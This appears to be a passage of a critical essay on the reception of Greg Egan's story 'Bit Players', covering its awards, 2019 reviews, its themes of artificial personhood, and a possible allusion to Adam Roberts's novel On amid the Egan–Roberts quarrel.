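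"Bit Players" was nominated in 2020 for Japan's Seiun Award, which members of the country's annual science fiction convention vote on. The nomination came six years after the story was first published, as foreign stories become eligible only after they have appeared in Japanese. It lost to another Egan story, "Uncanny Valley", about a dead writer's robot copy.

In English, the second story did better than the first. "3-adica" came third in the *Asimov's* readers' poll in 2019. "Bit Players" seems not to have placed in the Locus Awards for its year, although two of Egan's other stories from 2014, "Seventh Sight" and "Shadow Flock", came 31st and 34th among the novelettes. It's hard to tell whether voters disliked "Bit Players" or missed it, because it was a free story in an online magazine with plenty of competition, and there is only one harsh review from the time to go on.

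### The reviews of 2019

Most of the later attention to "Bit Players" came through *The Best of Greg Egan*. According to Letson, Egan chose the collection's twenty stories himself to outline his career of nearly thirty years. He included "Bit Players" and both sequels, so he evidently didn't share Rothman's opinion of the story.

Letson's review went online in June 2019 and appeared in the July issue of *Locus*, the trade magazine of science fiction. He uses the phrase "so sloppily worked out" to describe the story's "sideways-gravity world", the game made by its villain, SludgeNet. At least one summary of Egan's work has quoted the phrase without saying what it describes, which makes it read as a criticism of Egan's craft that Letson doesn't make.

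Letson reads the three stories as being about AI personhood, and he also places them in a longer development in Egan's work. The narrator of "Learning to Be Me" (1990) carries a crystalline device that copies everything in his brain, and he is terrified because he can't tell which of the two is really him. Letson contrasts this "apparently bottomless uncertainty" with stories in which Egan insists on "the reality of the Other", natural or artificial, and on a moral duty that follows from it. He puts the stories about the bit players in the second group.

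That seems right, and it helps to explain why these stories are less frightening than their premise. Sagreda is made of pieces of strangers, so she has much more reason than the narrator of "Learning to Be Me" to doubt that she is anybody, but her doubts are about the planet. Once she learns what she is, she has to work out how to stay alive and get out, and other people in the same position can help her. Letson lists refugees, exiles and "unpersons" among the recurring figures in Egan's work, and a group of undocumented minds looking for somewhere that will run them would fit all three descriptions.

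The other notices of the book are much shorter. Publishers Weekly gave the trilogy one sentence, with no verdict, and singled out other stories for praise, such as "Luminous" and "Oracle". It warned that the mathematics "can prove daunting", as it does in "3-adica". Booklist's *Book Review* (2019) gave the collection a starred review and said that Egan's characters had grown "more nuanced and empathetic" over the years. Sorting the stories by theme, it put "Crystal Nights" under artificial intelligence but "Bit Players" under humanity's relationship to technology. This looks like a slip, since Sagreda is an artificial mind, though the label has some basis because she is made from human brains and the story is largely about what a company does with them.

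In December, Locus' *Staff Picks* (2019) named the book among the magazine's top collections of the year. Like the starred review, this selection covers twenty stories together, so it is little help in judging any three of them.

### Adam Roberts and *On*

The game in "Bit Players" is based on a pulp novel called *East*, by William Tush. A MetaFilter user called aught was "pretty sure" that this was a cheeky reference to the British science fiction writer and literature professor Adam Roberts and his novel *On*. Seven members marked the comment as a favourite, more than any other in the thread.

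The two worlds are alike. SF Encyclopedia's *Roberts, Adam* describes *On* (2001) as a novel about people who scrape a living on the ledges of an endless cliff, which is really the surface of the Earth after an upheaval turned gravity sideways. The encyclopedia calls this upheaval "scantily rationalized", a criticism Sagreda could also make of the Calamity.

Roberts had already reviewed Egan's novel *Incandescence* in 2008, for the online magazine Strange Horizons. Half of the book takes place in a small world called the Splinter, where insect-like people with no industry or astronomy work out the physics of gravity, partly by firing pebbles from a spring-loaded tube and watching how they move. Roberts's main objection was that finding things out "is not enough in itself" to sustain a novel. He argued that fiction holds a reader by delaying the explanation, whereas Egan explains everything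 all the time. He found the dialogue dry and the characters little more than a means of rehearsing the scientific method. He also rewrote a love scene from Henry James in clinical language to make fun of the way Egan describes alien mating.

Egan replied in March 2009 in *Anatomy of a Hatchet Job*. He accepted that any reviewer may dislike a book and say so, but charged that Roberts's real reason was boredom with science, and that he had padded it out with bad arguments against everything else. Egan held that mathematics and the natural sciences are interesting in themselves and as fit to be the centre of a novel as anything else. A blogger who sided with him in *Greg Egan Self Defense* (2009) thought the reply unnecessary because the review discredited itself. The same post quotes a later comment in which Roberts predicted that Egan would "still be a major figure" when Roberts and his review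 were forgotten, which the blogger took for mock humility.

One of the smaller quarrels between Egan and Roberts is directly relevant to "Bit Players". The people of the Splinter call their directions *shomal*, *junub*, *rarb* and *sharq*, and Roberts wanted to know why Egan hadn't just written north, south, east and west. The words are already compass directions in Arabic and Persian, a joke Egan accused Roberts of missing. Egan replied that the English words would mislead, because a reader who saw "east" would suppose that anybody who kept going that way would end up where they started, as on the Earth. Five years later he published "Bit Players", in which the world is based on a bad novel called *East* and its official history fails because of exactly that fact about the Earth.

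This coincidence makes aught's guess more likely but doesn't prove it. Neither Egan nor Roberts appears to have commented on it publicly. The name Tush, which aught noted is slang for the backside, would suit any hack. *On* is also neither pulp nor very obscure, since it was published by Gollancz, a major London publisher, though a satirist probably wouldn't mind being inaccurate about that. And Egan needed a world with an elementary mistake in its physics, which he could have invented himself. But disasters that tip gravity over are rare in fiction, and Egan had good reason to know Roberts's work, so he probably had *On* in mind.

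Aught went further after a second reading and took the whole story as a rebuttal of the *Incandescence* review, with the message "My cardboard characters can kick the ass of your silly novel's big idea". This is partly plausible, since Sagreda, like Roi, reasons about her world from the way things fall. Her world fails that scrutiny, unlike Roi's, so Egan may have put one of his own characters into a Roberts novel to test its premise. Still, the plot has nothing to do with the quarrel, and Egan could have borrowed Roberts's cliff without meaning the whole story as retaliation.

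If Egan meant a joke about *On* as a rebuttal, it wasn't entirely fair. According to SF Encyclopedia, Roberts builds each novel around a thought experiment and is relatively indifferent to its consequences. Aught, who read everything by both men, similarly thought that Roberts uses big ideas he hasn't always thought through to see how people behave in unusual situations. Someone who reads *On* for the people on its ledges may not care that an object could gain energy by falling round the planet. Such a joke would judge Roberts's novel by its physics, whereas Roberts had judged Egan's by its suspense and dialogue. Roberts had also told Egan that fiction should hold back its revelations, but when Egan held one back in "Bit Players", Rothman complained that it took far too long.

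By then the hostility had become less simple. Roberts later reviewed Egan's *Orthogonal*, a series about alien physicists in a universe with different laws, and a poster in a forum thread titled *Greg Egan* describes the result as a debate between pro-Egan and anti-Egan sides. In 2014 Jonathan Strahan, the guest editor who had published "Bit Players", included new stories by Egan and Roberts in his anthology *Reach for Infinity*.

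In the same year Roberts published *Bête*, a novel about animals that have computer chips in their heads and can talk, and that may or may not be conscious. Its hero is a travelling butcher who denies that the animals have rights. People who share his view often cut out the animals' tongues to stop them talking, which is a cruder method than SludgeNet's practice of silencing characters by deleting them.
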